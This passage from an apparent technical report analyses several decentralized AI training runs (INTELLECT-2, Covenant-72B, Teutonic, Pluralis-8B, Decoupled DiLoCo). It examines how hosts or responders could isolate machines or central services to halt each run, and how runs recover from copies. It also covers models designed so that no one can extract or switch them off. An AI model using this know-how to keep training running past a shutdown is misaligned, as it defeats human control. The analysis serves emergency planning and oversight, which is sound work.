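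A generating machine would have looked to its host much like one serving a finished model to customers. All 4,096 attempts in a round, at 10,000 tokens each, would come to less than 200 megabytes of text. But the host could have told the two apart because the generating machine downloaded a new 62-gigabyte model several times a day, which serving customers doesn't require.

### Cutting off a generator and cutting off the trainer

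If a provider had isolated one generating machine, the central software would have stopped receiving its heartbeats and removed it from the pool, and other machines would have supplied the missing attempts. With 800 equal machines, the loss would have been about 0.1% of generating capacity. Losing half of them would have slowed the run but not undone any training. In the main experiment, enough attempts were ready about 29 minutes after each set of parameters was sent out. With half the machines, that wait would at most have doubled, and the trainer would have been idle for longer.

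The trainer did only about a fifth of the computing, but isolating it would have stopped the learning. The generators could have finished the current batch, but nothing would have used their attempts to improve the model's parameters. Resuming would have required another suitable cluster and a recent copy of the model. The relay servers kept the last five versions, and every generating machine held one. The training software was public. Restarting from one of those copies would have lost the optimizer's records and perhaps a few rounds of work. To do more than delay the run, a responder would also have had to deal with the copies.

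The run also depended on a central program, the orchestrator, and a registration service, which Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge were "potential single points of failure". Prime Intellect described participation as permissionless, and anyone could register a machine, but it couldn't start work until the orchestrator had sent it a signed invitation. The relay servers accepted connections only from machines already on the list. The orchestrator and the registration service both ran in a centrally managed server cluster, protected by the internet company Cloudflare. The host of that cluster could probably have halted the run without interfering with any of the generating machines. The team planned to replace both services with a peer-to-peer system, which would have removed that way of stopping the run but still left a single trainer.

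### Doubts about what INTELLECT-2 learned

Rewards on the training problems rose during the run, yet the finished model was barely better than QwQ-32B. In the team's own tests, it gained 2.2 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, which is less than one extra problem solved. It gained 1.7 points on a coding benchmark and half a point or less on two other tests, and lost 1.9 points on a test of instruction following. The team had also hoped that the model would learn to think for a length set by the user, but it didn't. Prime Intellect conceded in its announcement of the finished model, *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025), that large general gains were hard to obtain from a model that had already gone through so much reinforcement learning.

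Differences this small can come from the way the tests are run. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation is All You Need* that subtle changes in test conditions can substantially shift the scores of reasoning models, including QwQ-32B. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared INTELLECT-2 with its starting model question by question and found that, after accounting for guessing, very few answers had changed between right and wrong. They conjecture that the training left the model largely unchanged, though they call this result preliminary.

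The training settings make the conjecture plausible. Jaghouar and colleagues had seen the model collapse in trial runs, so they limited gradient size very tightly to delay collapse. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that hundreds of outside machines can supply one trainer, but weak evidence that such a network can improve a strong model.

### INTELLECT-3 and after

Prime Intellect returned to a centralized setting for its next model, INTELLECT-3, a larger reinforcement learning run in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. The technical report, *INTELLECT-3* (2025), describes an updated version of the software behind INTELLECT-2, which again runs generation and training side by side. This division of work evidently suits a single cluster too, and Epoch AI thinks the run's success prepares the way for larger decentralized runs.

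By the fall of 2026, the company was offering training, computing and access to finished models, along with a coding agent. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how this agent directed more than 2,000 others in rewriting its own code over two weeks. The agents worked in over 10,000 of the company's sandboxes, which are closed environments for running programs, and used the model GLM-5.3 through the company's inference service. The company had once relied on other people's machines, but it now ran a service that it could cut off itself.

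## Covenant-72B: open participation over a shared storage service

On September 12, 2025, the company Covenant AI began training a 72-billion-parameter language model on machines contributed by anyone who chose to join. INTELLECT-1 had admitted only approved participants. According to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a newcomer opened an online storage account, posted the account's location and a read key on a public blockchain, and started submitting work. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1 and about a twentieth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. In *ImportAI 449*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the number of participants at about 20. He thought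 people would have been pleased to use such a model in 2023 or 2024 but that it might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

Participants didn't need approval, but few people could afford to take part. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together rent for about $50 an hour, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. Cruz, who works for the rival developer Macrocosmos, calls this "permissionless" only in the protocol sense. At the run's normal pace, its 6,190 rounds would take about 91 days, so renting the chips for the whole run would have cost around $110,000. Most of the servers were therefore probably in commercial data centers, where a provider could have isolated them.

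### Sending one change in 64

The run used SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo that sends only the largest changes. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, introduced it. As in DiLoCo, each replica trains alone, here for 30 inner steps, and computes its pseudo-gradient Δᵢ. It then does the following:

1. It adds what it left unsent in earlier rounds, selects the largest values and rounds them: sᵢ = Q(Top₆₄(βeᵢ + Δᵢ))
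2. It stores whatever it has not sent this time: eᵢ ← βeᵢ + Δᵢ − sᵢ
3. It combines the messages of all n contributors and updates the shared parameters: θ ← θ − α(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

Top₆₄ splits the parameters into blocks of 4,096, keeps the 64 values of greatest magnitude in each block, and sets the others to zero. Q rounds each remaining value to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits. The stored remainder eᵢ starts at zero, and β = 0.95 shrinks old remainders by 5% each round. The outer step size α was 1 for most of the run.

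Carrying the remainder forward is known as error feedback. Suppose a parameter changes by 0.02 in every round, too little to be among the top 64. After two rounds its accumulated value is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.039, and after ten it is 0.16. Eventually it will probably be large enough to send. A parameter that moves up in one round and down in the next never builds up much of a remainder, so little is lost by not sending it.

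This is similar to momentum, and step 3 has no separate momentum term. Sarfi and colleagues tested the similarity on a 512-million-parameter model. Removing the outer momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.760 to 2.868. Letting each replica keep its own momentum, and deleting the largest quarter of its entries after every round, brought the loss back to 2.761. Error feedback works similarly, since it also removes the largest entries from a running total. Adding the top-64 rule to ordinary DiLoCo worked badly, perhaps because the outer momentum kept pushing the model in the directions of the few large values it had received.

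### How much the participants sent

Besides its 2 bits, each value needs a label for its position in the block. There are 4,096 positions, or 2^12, so the label takes 12 bits. A block that would have taken 4,096 numbers of 32 bits now takes 64 numbers of 14 bits:

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

This is the compression that Lidin and colleagues report. Measured against 16-bit values it would be 73. For the full model of 72.75 billion parameters, the upload per round comes to:

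72.75 billion × (64 ÷ 4,096) × 14 bits ≈ 15.9 gigabits, or about 2 gigabytes

INTELLECT-1, which has a seventh as many parameters, sent 18.6 gigabytes per synchronization. Position labels make up most of Covenant-72B's 2 gigabytes. In theory, 7.4 bits per label would be enough, but Lidin and colleagues found that getting close to that minimum slowed the system down too much.

Downloads were much larger because each participant fetched everyone else's message and computed the whole sum itself, whereas INTELLECT-1's nodes had passed partial sums around a ring. With 17 contributors, each participant downloaded about 32 gigabytes per round.

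Each round had a fixed 20 minutes for computing, and the exchange then took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time, compared with 83% for INTELLECT-1 over its intercontinental links. Lidin and colleagues report the 70-second average for connections of at most 110 megabits per second up and 500 down, which can't be right. At those speeds, the upload alone would take 145 seconds and the downloads more than eight minutes. If the figures are really in megabytes per second, the transfers would take about 18 and 64 seconds, which is close to the reported average if they overlap. A participant would then have needed a link of around 4 gigabits per second. Either way, *The Bittensor Schism* (2026), published by TAO Daily, a news site devoted to the blockchain behind the run, is misleading when it describes the contributors as using commodity chips and home internet connections.

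The compression's effect on quality is harder to determine. In tests on a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas and 15 inner steps, SparseLoCo had a loss of 2.70 when it sent the top 3.1% of values, against 2.69 for ordinary data parallelism and 2.76 for DiLoCo. Sending the same number of randomly chosen values gave 2.98. But Covenant-72B sent only 1.6%, and the best share to send grows with the number of inner steps. At 1.6%, with 16 replicas, SparseLoCo did slightly better than DiLoCo when synchronizing every 15 steps (2.76 against 2.77) and worse when synchronizing every 50 (2.92 against 2.87). Covenant-72B synchronized every 30 steps, which is between those two settings. In the largest controlled comparison, on a 2-billion-parameter model, SparseLoCo sent 6.25% of values and had a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.34 for data parallelism.

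### How the validator chose contributions

A run open to strangers needs a way to reject bad work, especially if it pays them. Covenant AI's system, Gauntlet, gives this job to a validator, a participant that has deposited tokens on the blockchain as a stake and scores the other participants. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring and an earlier run that used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

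The main test measures whether a contribution improves the model. The validator takes a sample of text D, measures the model's loss L on it, applies a small step c in the direction of participant i's submission, and measures again:

LossScoreᵢ = L(θ, D) − L(θ − csᵢ, D)

A positive score means that the submission lowered the loss. It doesn't prove that the participant did any training, because participants can read one another's uploads and could submit a copy. So the validator assigns each participant its own portion of the training text and scores the submission on both that text and other text. A participant who trained on the assigned portion should usually score better on it, while one who copied should show no consistent difference.

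Scoring takes time, and in the 1.2-billion-parameter run the validators could test only five participants per round. The scores also fluctuate from one round to the next. Gauntlet therefore converts them into rankings for OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games, which produces a stable rating from occasional contests. Validators also run much quicker checks on many more participants. They check whether the submission arrived in the short window at the end of the round, whether it has the right format, and whether a few sampled parameters match the validator's copy of the model. In the 2025 design, each failure cuts part of the participant's score by a quarter, so five failures in a row reduce that part to 24% of its original value.

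A participant's payment rises with the square of the gap between its score and the lowest score in the group. Someone with many chips therefore earns more by running one strong participant than several weak ones. In the 72-billion-parameter run, the software also rescaled submissions relative to their median size so that a single huge update could not dominate the others.

The validator then published a list of at most 20 participants whose submissions everyone should combine. Covenant AI set the rewards to attract slightly more than 20, so that replacements were ready if anyone dropped out. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work each round, and the run used the work of 16.9.

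The difference overstates the number of usable spare submissions. If the validator used only 17 submissions when it had room for 20, most of the other seven or so had failed its checks or were of poor quality, so there were probably no acceptable spares in those rounds. Participation was so low around the middle of the run that the team had to hold the learning rate flat for 13,500 inner steps (450 rounds) to keep training going until it reached its token target.

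At least 70 different participant IDs contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a minimum for the number of participants because an ID can pass from one owner to another. However, one owner could also register several IDs, so the true number could be lower.

### Isolating one participant

A data center hosting one of these servers would have seen eight chips repeatedly work for 20 minutes and then pause for about 70 seconds. During each pause, the server uploaded 2 gigabytes and downloaded about 32. Averaged over the whole round, the upload rate was only about 13 Mbps. With INTELLECT-1, a host might have been able to find the other machines from connection records. Covenant-72B's servers exchanged all their data through a storage company, so the host would have seen only that company's addresses.

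If the data center had isolated the server, the server's next submission would have missed the window. The validator would have put another participant on the list or gone ahead without one, and the run would have lost at most 20 minutes of one server's work and perhaps 6% of its speed. Covenant-72B should also have handled the loss of several servers at once more easily than INTELLECT-1, because it had a single list of participants and they didn't need to reach one another directly. In INTELLECT-1, chips could end up with conflicting lists of the surviving nodes. This comparison is an inference from the two designs, and no one seems to have tested Covenant-72B by removing a third of its servers on purpose.

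### How good the model was

Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with two that developers had trained in conventional data centers, LLM360's K2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. They ran all three through the same test software, without giving worked examples. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
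| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B scores higher than K2 on three of the seven tests and higher than Llama 2 on two, despite being trained on less text than either. However, Lidin and colleagues warn that the comparisons are "not fully controlled", because the models also differ in data, tokenizers and training recipes.

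The data seem to matter a good deal. Just before the end of training, the team switched from web text to a selected mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. This phase supplied about 1.3% of the tokens and raised the MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1. Without it, Covenant-72B would have scored below both other models on that test. The scores are good evidence that participants who exchanged a few gigabytes every 20 minutes could produce a competent model of this size, but they don't measure how much better the same text and chips would have done in one building.

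### What the participants shared

Every participant depended on Cloudflare's storage, the validator and the blockchain. Only the validator is known to have failed during the run, so the effects of losing the other two are inferred from how the system worked.

**Cloudflare R2.** Each participant uploaded its work to its own account on R2, the storage service run by Cloudflare, which also protected INTELLECT-2's control servers. Using R2 meant that participants didn't have to configure firewalls and that each upload had a reliable timestamp. Lidin and colleagues had acknowledged the drawback in 2025: "all communication must pass through the cloud provider". If Cloudflare had closed the accounts, participants could have finished the current round separately but could not have combined their work, so training of the shared model would have stopped within about 20 minutes. The accounts would have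 been easy to find because their locations were on a public blockchain.

Moving to another storage company would probably have taken hours or days. R2 uses the same interface as Amazon's S3 storage, as do many competing services, and participants could have posted their new addresses on the blockchain. The new service would have had to handle over 50 terabytes of downloads a day, since about 24 participants each downloaded 32 gigabytes or more per round. A responder who wanted a longer stop would have needed the other storage companies to help too.

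The Bittensor blockchain allows several validators, but only the one with the largest stake published the list of contributors for each round and kept the checkpoints that participants needed when they joined late or fell behind. If that validator had disappeared, participants would have had the files but no agreed list of which ones to combine.

Something like this happened by accident when the validator sometimes ran out of memory and crashed because the model was so large. Covenant AI reports that this could leave participants out of step with one another. The team changed the software to handle the crashes, and the run continued. The host of the leading validator could therefore have disrupted training by isolating one machine, though perhaps not for long. Another validator could presumably have taken over if it had enough hardware for a 72-billion-parameter model and the participants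 accepted its list. Losing the validator's own checkpoints need not have been serious, because every synchronized participant held the current parameters.

The run used the **Bittensor blockchain**, a public record that many computers copy and keep in agreement, so no single host can remove it by isolating its own machines. The blockchain provided a register of participants, a common clock, a place to post storage addresses, and a way to pay people in tokens. An ordinary server could have replaced the first three fairly quickly. Participants already knew where to find one another's files, so they might even have managed a few rounds without a register.

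The payments would have been much harder to replace. Most participants presumably joined for the tokens, and few would have stayed long without them at a cost of $50 an hour. Losing the blockchain might therefore have ended the run more slowly than losing the storage, but more permanently, unless Covenant AI had found another way to pay participants.

Covenant AI itself supplied the software, chose the training text and changed the settings during the run. It lowered the outer step size α from 1 to 0.65 when progress stalled late on, and shortened the rounds when participants found ways to work faster. Participants who ignored such changes would have fallen out of step with the validator and lost their pay, so Covenant AI could very likely have ended the run by telling everyone to stop. It could not have prevented a few of them from continuing separately with their own copies of the model.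 The company has since released intermediate and final checkpoints under a license that lets anyone use them.

### The break with Bittensor

Covenant AI left Bittensor on April 9, 2026, a few weeks after reporting the run. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves, who also co-wrote the 2025 Gauntlet paper, of controlling a supposedly decentralized network. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026), Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended emissions (the newly issued tokens that pay participants) to Covenant AI's parts of the network. Three people hold the keys for upgrading Bittensor, and Dare said Steeves effectively controlled all three.

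Steeves denied having any power to suspend emissions. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) quotes Steeves as saying that the projects were no longer running and that selling some of their tokens had affected emissions as any holder's sale would. Steeves did not answer the charge about the three key holders. Dare's motives are also in dispute, since TAO Daily reports that Dare sold about $10 million in tokens within hours of the announcement.

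Even on Steeves's account, a large holder could lower participants' earnings by selling tokens. If Dare is right, one person could have cut off their pay. Either way, someone could have put pressure on the run without involving any of the companies hosting its chips. That pressure would have taken time to work, and it would have required cooperation from people with an interest in keeping the network busy.

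Covenant AI said it would continue its training work elsewhere, and its researchers released a revised SparseLoCo paper in July 2026. Subnet 3, the part of Bittensor that had hosted the run, was back in use within four days. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026) reports that Steeves restarted it on April 13 under the name Teutonic, with a different training method and a model of only 0.9 billion parameters, while Dare still held the owner's key. Steeves had written the first version of the old system, so an outsider might have needed longer. But the restart shows how quickly a determined group can get a small run going again after its organizer leaves.

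Teutonic's participants each take the current best model, train it privately by any method, and submit the result instead of exchanging pseudo-gradients. If a submitted model predicts a set of test passages clearly better than the current best, it becomes the new best model. If a participant were isolated, the project would lose only that participant's latest attempt, but all participants still depend on whoever runs the comparison.

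The first full competition lasted from June 2 to August 10, 2026, and the best model changed 203 times. The winner has 8.6 billion parameters and, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, averages 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B. The page doesn't name the 12 datasets involved, so some of the test questions may have been in the training text. Steeves's stated goal is a model with a trillion parameters. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* offers a starting point for the next attempt, a model whose 110 billion parameters are still random numbers.

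## Pluralis-8B: home computers that each hold a fragment of the model

Every machine that trained INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B held the whole model, so taking part required a server with eight data-center chips. In the spring of 2026, the company Pluralis Research tried to lower that requirement by splitting a model into seven pieces, so that outsiders could train one piece on a single graphics card. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, also called Agora, and the training run, Pluralis-8B. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), an essay by a Pluralis researcher, set out the company's larger goal of a decentralized, publicly owned competitor to the largest AI developers.

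Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, half as much compute as INTELLECT-1.

### One passage through seven stages

Agora uses pipeline parallelism, with several copies of every stage. Machines called workers do the computing, and each has one graphics card and holds a copy of one stage. Lighter programs called trainers route data between the workers. They hold no part of the model and need no graphics card. A trainer handles a passage of 4,096 tokens as follows.

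1. It sends the passage to a worker in the first stage, choosing one with little work relative to its speed.
2. The worker returns its activations, and the trainer forwards them to a worker in the second stage. This continues until the last stage, which computes the loss.
3. The trainer then returns to the same workers in reverse order. It sends each one the activations that the worker originally received, along with the gradient from the stage after it.
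4. Each worker repeats its part of the calculation, keeps the gradient for its own parameters, and returns a gradient for the stage before.

A worker stores nothing about a passage between steps 2 and 4, so the worker is easy to replace. At the run's normal pace, 745 trainers each had one passage in progress, so every stage had work to do.

Pluralis let outsiders into only the five middle stages. The numbers of machines are those for most of the run:

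| Stage | Part of the model | Pluralis machines | Outside machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Token embeddings, 6 layers | 8 | None |
| Each of the five middle stages | 4 layers | 4 | About 12 |
| Last | 6 layers, output and loss | 16 | None |

### Hundredfold compression between stages

The activations for one passage contain 5,120 numbers per token, which adds up to 671 megabits for the whole passage at 32 bits per number. Sending them over a 200 Mbps connection would take more than three seconds, while a worker needs only about 0.3 seconds to do its computation.

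Agora reduces the 671 megabits to about 6.7 by restricting the model itself. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total for each token. In Pluralis-8B, the layers can add only combinations of about 51 fixed directions in the 5,120-dimensional space. A position on a tabletop needs only two coordinates, even though the table stands in a three-dimensional room. In the same way, a token here needs only 51 numbers. Let X be the activations, F a fixed part that both machines already know, and U a matrix whose 51 columns are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The machines then compute:

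sender: C = (X − F)U

receiver: X = CUᵀ + F

Only C crosses the internet. The receiver recovers X exactly, because the layers can't add anything outside the 51 directions. The drawback is a more constrained model, with 8.6 billion trainable parameters instead of the about 12 billion that an unrestricted model of the same shape would have.

### Averaging 5% at a time

The copies of a stage also have to stay similar. At each step, the workers in a stage process 2,048 passages between them, which took about 50 seconds, and then each worker updates its own copy using only its own gradients. Every 20 steps, the workers average 5% of their parameters, a different 5% each time, so averaging the whole stage takes 400 steps, or about five and a half hours.

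Training continues during the exchange, so a worker's parameters have changed by the time the average arrives. The worker applies the average as a correction:

new value = current value + (average − value it sent)

Suppose a worker sends 2.00 for some parameter and trains its own value down to 1.97 before the average comes back as 1.90. The worker then sets the parameter to 1.97 + (1.90 − 2.00) = 1.87. Replacing the value with 1.90 would have discarded the training done during the exchange. Streaming DiLoCo similarly overlaps its exchanges with training, but Agora has no outer optimizer.

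Because the copies differ slightly, a trainer must send each passage back to the same workers that first processed it. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, sending passages back to randomly chosen workers instead raised the loss by about 0.4 after 8,000 steps.

### Forty days of training

The run lasted from May 14 to June 23, 2026, and covered 500 billion tokens. Pluralis trained the model alone for the first 5,000 of about 60,000 steps, then opened the middle stages to the public. 176 people or groups contributed 330 machines, which joined 669 times and left 607 times. Pluralis admitted about 60 outside machines at a time, but demand was much greater. Requests came from 612 internet addresses, 208 of which were ever admitted.

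Avraham and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the tokens processed per second by the combined theoretical speed of the graphics cards. Agora processed 4.2 tokens per trillion operations, 63% of the figure for a similar model on a centralized cluster of H100s. Distance probably caused part of the difference. The machines with the longest network delays processed about 40% fewer passages than those with the shortest, although they also tended to have slower cards. Connections faster than the required 200 Mbps made no difference.

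Pluralis-8B's final loss was 2.41. A centralized reference run, which covered only the first 27,000 steps, had a slightly lower loss at the same points. Both runs used the same compression and sparse averaging, so the comparison isolates the effect of slow and unreliable machines. It can't show how much better a conventionally trained model would have been with the same data.

### Losing machines

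Around step 40,000, many outside machines left at once, perhaps because of an outage at a company hosting them. The model's loss rose briefly and recovered without intervention within a few thousand steps, which would have taken a day or two. INTELLECT-1 had to return to a checkpoint after losing a third of its nodes, but Avraham and colleagues don't say how many machines left the Pluralis-8B run, so it is hard to say which system tolerated departures better.

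The team also deliberately caused failures while training a 1-billion-parameter model with four stages and 16 workers per stage. Some workers stopped responding during averaging, and others disconnected partway through. As the failures became more frequent, learning slowed. It nearly stalled between steps 9,000 and 12,000, when fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed each round of averaging. Once the faulty workers were gone, learning returned to its earlier pace.

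The 85% is a share of the workers that the others still expect to take part. A fully disconnected machine soon stops being counted, so isolating 15% of the machines would not necessarily stall a run. In a separate test, the team cut each middle stage from 16 workers to 8, and the loss stayed close to that of an undisturbed run. Workers with bad connections do more harm than absent ones, so Agora's software makes a worker quit after it fails two of three consecutive rounds. The 85% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from a single run in which the failure rate kept changing.

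If a provider had isolated one outside machine during the main run, trainers would have sent its passages to other copies of the same stage. The run would have lost under 1% of its computing power. Another applicant could have taken the machine's place, although a newcomer usually needed about seven hours to catch up. For the first 400 steps, a newcomer only received averages, and for the next 100 it processed text without contributing to the averages.

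### What a seized machine would reveal

An outside machine held 4 of the model's 32 layers. Those layers can't turn text into activations or activations back into text, so nobody could run them as a language model or use them to test what the whole model could do. Splitting the model makes it harder to steal but also leaves an investigator with much less to examine.

The machine's network records would be more useful. Each stage has its own directory, which workers use to find one another, so a seized worker could lead to the other 15 or so machines in its stage. It would also have the addresses of trainers, and each trainer needs a list of workers in every stage.

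If the machine is in someone's home, no cloud company is involved, and the obvious intermediary is the internet provider. Outside machines typically processed about 80 passages a minute. Each passage involved two uploads and three downloads of 6.7 megabits, so the average traffic was roughly:

upload: 80 × 2 × 6.7 ÷ 60 ≈ 18 Mbps

download: 80 × 3 × 6.7 ÷ 60 ≈ 27 Mbps

The worker also sent about 180 megabytes for averaging about every 16 minutes. Its overall traffic was a steady stream, unlike DiLoCo's bursts. The stream was comparable to several people watching high-definition video, but it ran all night and in both directions. An internet company's billing records don't show which chips a customer owns. The company could cut the line, but this would disconnect the whole household, and the owner could move the computer to another connection.

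The number of machines in homes is uncertain. Gaming cards made up 55% of the total, and L40S data-center cards made up 22%. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of memory, many times what a home computer usually has, so a large share of the machines were probably rented servers. According to Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, its runs combine home machines with ones rented from major clouds and from small operators on graphics-card marketplaces. Cloud companies could therefore have isolated some of the machines directly.

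### The machines that only Pluralis ran

Pluralis itself would have been a much easier target for a responder. Every passage went through the first and last stages, which existed only on the company's own machines in data centers. Isolating either stage would have stopped training at once. The outsiders would have been left with the middle 20 layers and had to train a new beginning and end for the model.

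Pluralis also provided most of the computing power. Its 24 machines in the first and last stages supplied 30% of the total at the run's peak. If its 20 machines in the middle stages used the same cards, the company's share was about 56%. Early in the run, Pluralis Research's *Agora* dashboard showed its share at 92%. The run could probably have continued, more slowly, if every outside machine had been isolated.

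Several other parts depended on the company:

- **Admission.** A single server, the Authorizer, checked each machine, assigned it to a stage and gave it a short-lived credential. Workers refused connections from any machine without a valid one. If a host had isolated the Authorizer, newcomers could not have joined, and existing members would have lost access as their credentials expired. Pluralis could also remove a particular machine by declining to renew its credential.
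- **Averaging.** Only Pluralis machines combined the parameters, because an unreliable machine in that role could spoil the round for everyone. Without them, the outsiders' copies would have drifted apart.
- **Trainers.** Pluralis probably ran these too, since it assigned their text and restarted them when they finished it. When many trainers dropped out around step 52,000, the whole pipeline slowed down.
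- **Monitoring and checkpoints.** The company recorded which machines were present and saved the model to cloud storage every 500 steps, or about every seven hours. Outsiders needed these checkpoints to join.

Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized", but they hope that later versions will work without a central coordinator. Pluralis had all the weights in this run, because it had workers in all seven stages and stored the checkpoints, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has them all.

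Smaller projects have the same weakness. The server for CrowdGPT, a volunteer project, crashed under a rush of users in December 2026. *Crowd-v1*, the page for CrowdGPT's first model, describes participants downloading all of the roughly 657 million parameters, which start out as random numbers. Unlike Agora's workers, they would still have had the entire model after the crash, but they presumably couldn't combine their training without the server.

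### Models that nobody can extract

Pluralis wants to pay contributors from the income a model earns. Long (2024) argues in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that this works only if people can't take the model and run it more cheaply elsewhere. Splitting the model into stages isn't enough to prevent that, because someone could leave and rejoin until they had collected every stage. Of the 208 internet addresses admitted to Pluralis-8B, at least 106 joined more than once.

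Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose to make pieces collected at different times incompatible. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its activations by a matrix A, and the next begins by multiplying them by B. Every so often, the two stages agree on a random matrix T, change their parameters, and delete T:

A → AT

B → T⁻¹B

The two changes cancel, since AT × T⁻¹B = AB, so the model behaves as before. With single numbers in place of matrices, if A = 6 and B = 2, their product is 12. A change with T = 3 turns them into 18 and 2/3, and a second change with T = 5 turns those into 90 and 2/15. Both pairs still multiply to 12. But someone who copied 18 after the first change and 2/15 after the second would get a product of 2.4. In a real model, repairing the mismatch would mean finding a matrix with millions of entries.

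In a simulation with a 1-billion-parameter model, the method slowed the finished model by about 3% with a change every 30 seconds. Small models trained with the method reached almost the same loss as ordinary ones. When the researchers joined mismatched pieces of a 1-billion-parameter model, the result performed no better than a model with random parameters. Training it back to a useful level took at least 60% of the compute needed to train from scratch.

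That would deter most thieves, but it doesn't meet Long's own 2024 definition, which requires extraction to cost more than training a new model. The 60% figure also comes from one fairly simple attack on a small model. Long and colleagues describe a cheaper attack, which records the activations for the same text at two times and calculates the missing matrix from them. They consider it impractical and easy to block. All their experiments ran on single machines, so nobody has shown that the method works in a real network with hostile participants.

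The protection also depends on how many machines an attacker controls. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of collecting a matching set of pieces as:

probability ≈ (n − 2) × (3pR)^S

Here n is the number of changes so far, p the attacker's share of the machines, R the number of copies of each stage, and S the number of stages. More stages help only while 3pR is below 1. With 16 copies of each stage, about as many as Pluralis-8B had, 3pR reaches 1 when an attacker controls about 2% of the machines, and the formula no longer guarantees any protection. Pluralis-8B doesn't seem to have used the method. It was trained with AdamW, which keeps a record of the size of past gradients, and the published version of the method needs an optimizer that doesn't.

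A model of this kind might have no owner who could switch it off, which is a worry for emergency planning. Long named this the "No-Off Problem" in 2024 but argued that decentralized training would still reduce overall risk, because it is more transparent than a company's private work and more people share in governing it. The 2026 proposal weakens the transparency argument. The code and data can be public, but Long and colleagues concede that nobody could inspect or disable the weights, and that people might use such networks to run harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that participants monitor the model's behavior together.

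Isolation could still work against such a network if responders reached every copy of one stage at about the same time, since the remaining stages would be useless without it. But the network's operators would want to back up all the stages at the same moment, as a matching set, because without backups an ordinary outage could destroy the model. Anyone who held that set would have the whole model and could restart it elsewhere.

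## Google and Core Automation: one operator, distant data centers

Large developers have their own reasons to spread a training run over several sites. Their chips are already in different places, and the more chips a run uses, the more often one of them breaks. In April 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research published Decoupled DiLoCo, a version of DiLoCo that keeps training when whole groups of machines drop out. Disconnecting one site would do little to stop such a run. But Google owns the chips, the buildings and the network, so it could shut down the whole run by itself.

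### Learners and a syncer

Streaming DiLoCo still required its replicas to stay synchronized. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes how the Google team removed that requirement by dividing the run into learners and a syncer. Each learner is a smaller data-parallel job whose replicas average their gradients after every batch. For example, a cluster with room for 64 replicas could run eight learners of eight replicas each. The syncer, which needs no AI chips, holds the shared parameters and performs the outer step.

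The team split the model into 24 fragments and synchronized each one every 24 steps, so one fragment was due at every step. Each synchronization works as follows.

1. Each learner trains on its own data without waiting for anyone. After every step, it reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received the fragment.
2. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments, the quorum was one.
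3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer so that slower learners can take part. This grace window fits inside the two steps that the whole exchange may take, so no learner sits idle because of it.
4. The syncer collects the fragment from every learner that reported, merges the changes, takes the outer step and sends out the result.
5. Each learner overwrites its own copy of the fragment and carries on training.

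A learner that has gone silent counts for nothing in step 4, and the others never notice. Those that do report count according to their work:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

Suppose a healthy learner has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps. Its weight is its tokens times its tokens per step, both in millions, or 24 × 1 = 24. A learner running at half speed has processed 12 million tokens in 12 steps, so its weight is 12 × 1 = 12. A third learner has lost half its chips but still takes 24 steps, with batches half as large. It has also processed 12 million tokens, but its weight is only 12 × 0.5 = 6 because its tokens are spread over more steps and each step was noisier.

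The team also changed how it averages the learners' pseudo-gradients. These are nearly perpendicular to one another, as they were in Streaming DiLoCo, and the average of M perpendicular vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √M. With plain averaging, a run that fell from eight learners to four would suddenly take outer steps about 40% longer. The team instead averages the lengths and directions separately, which keeps the step about the same size regardless of the number of learners. They introduced this to avoid retuning the optimizer for each number of learners, but it should also reduce the disruption when several disappear at once.

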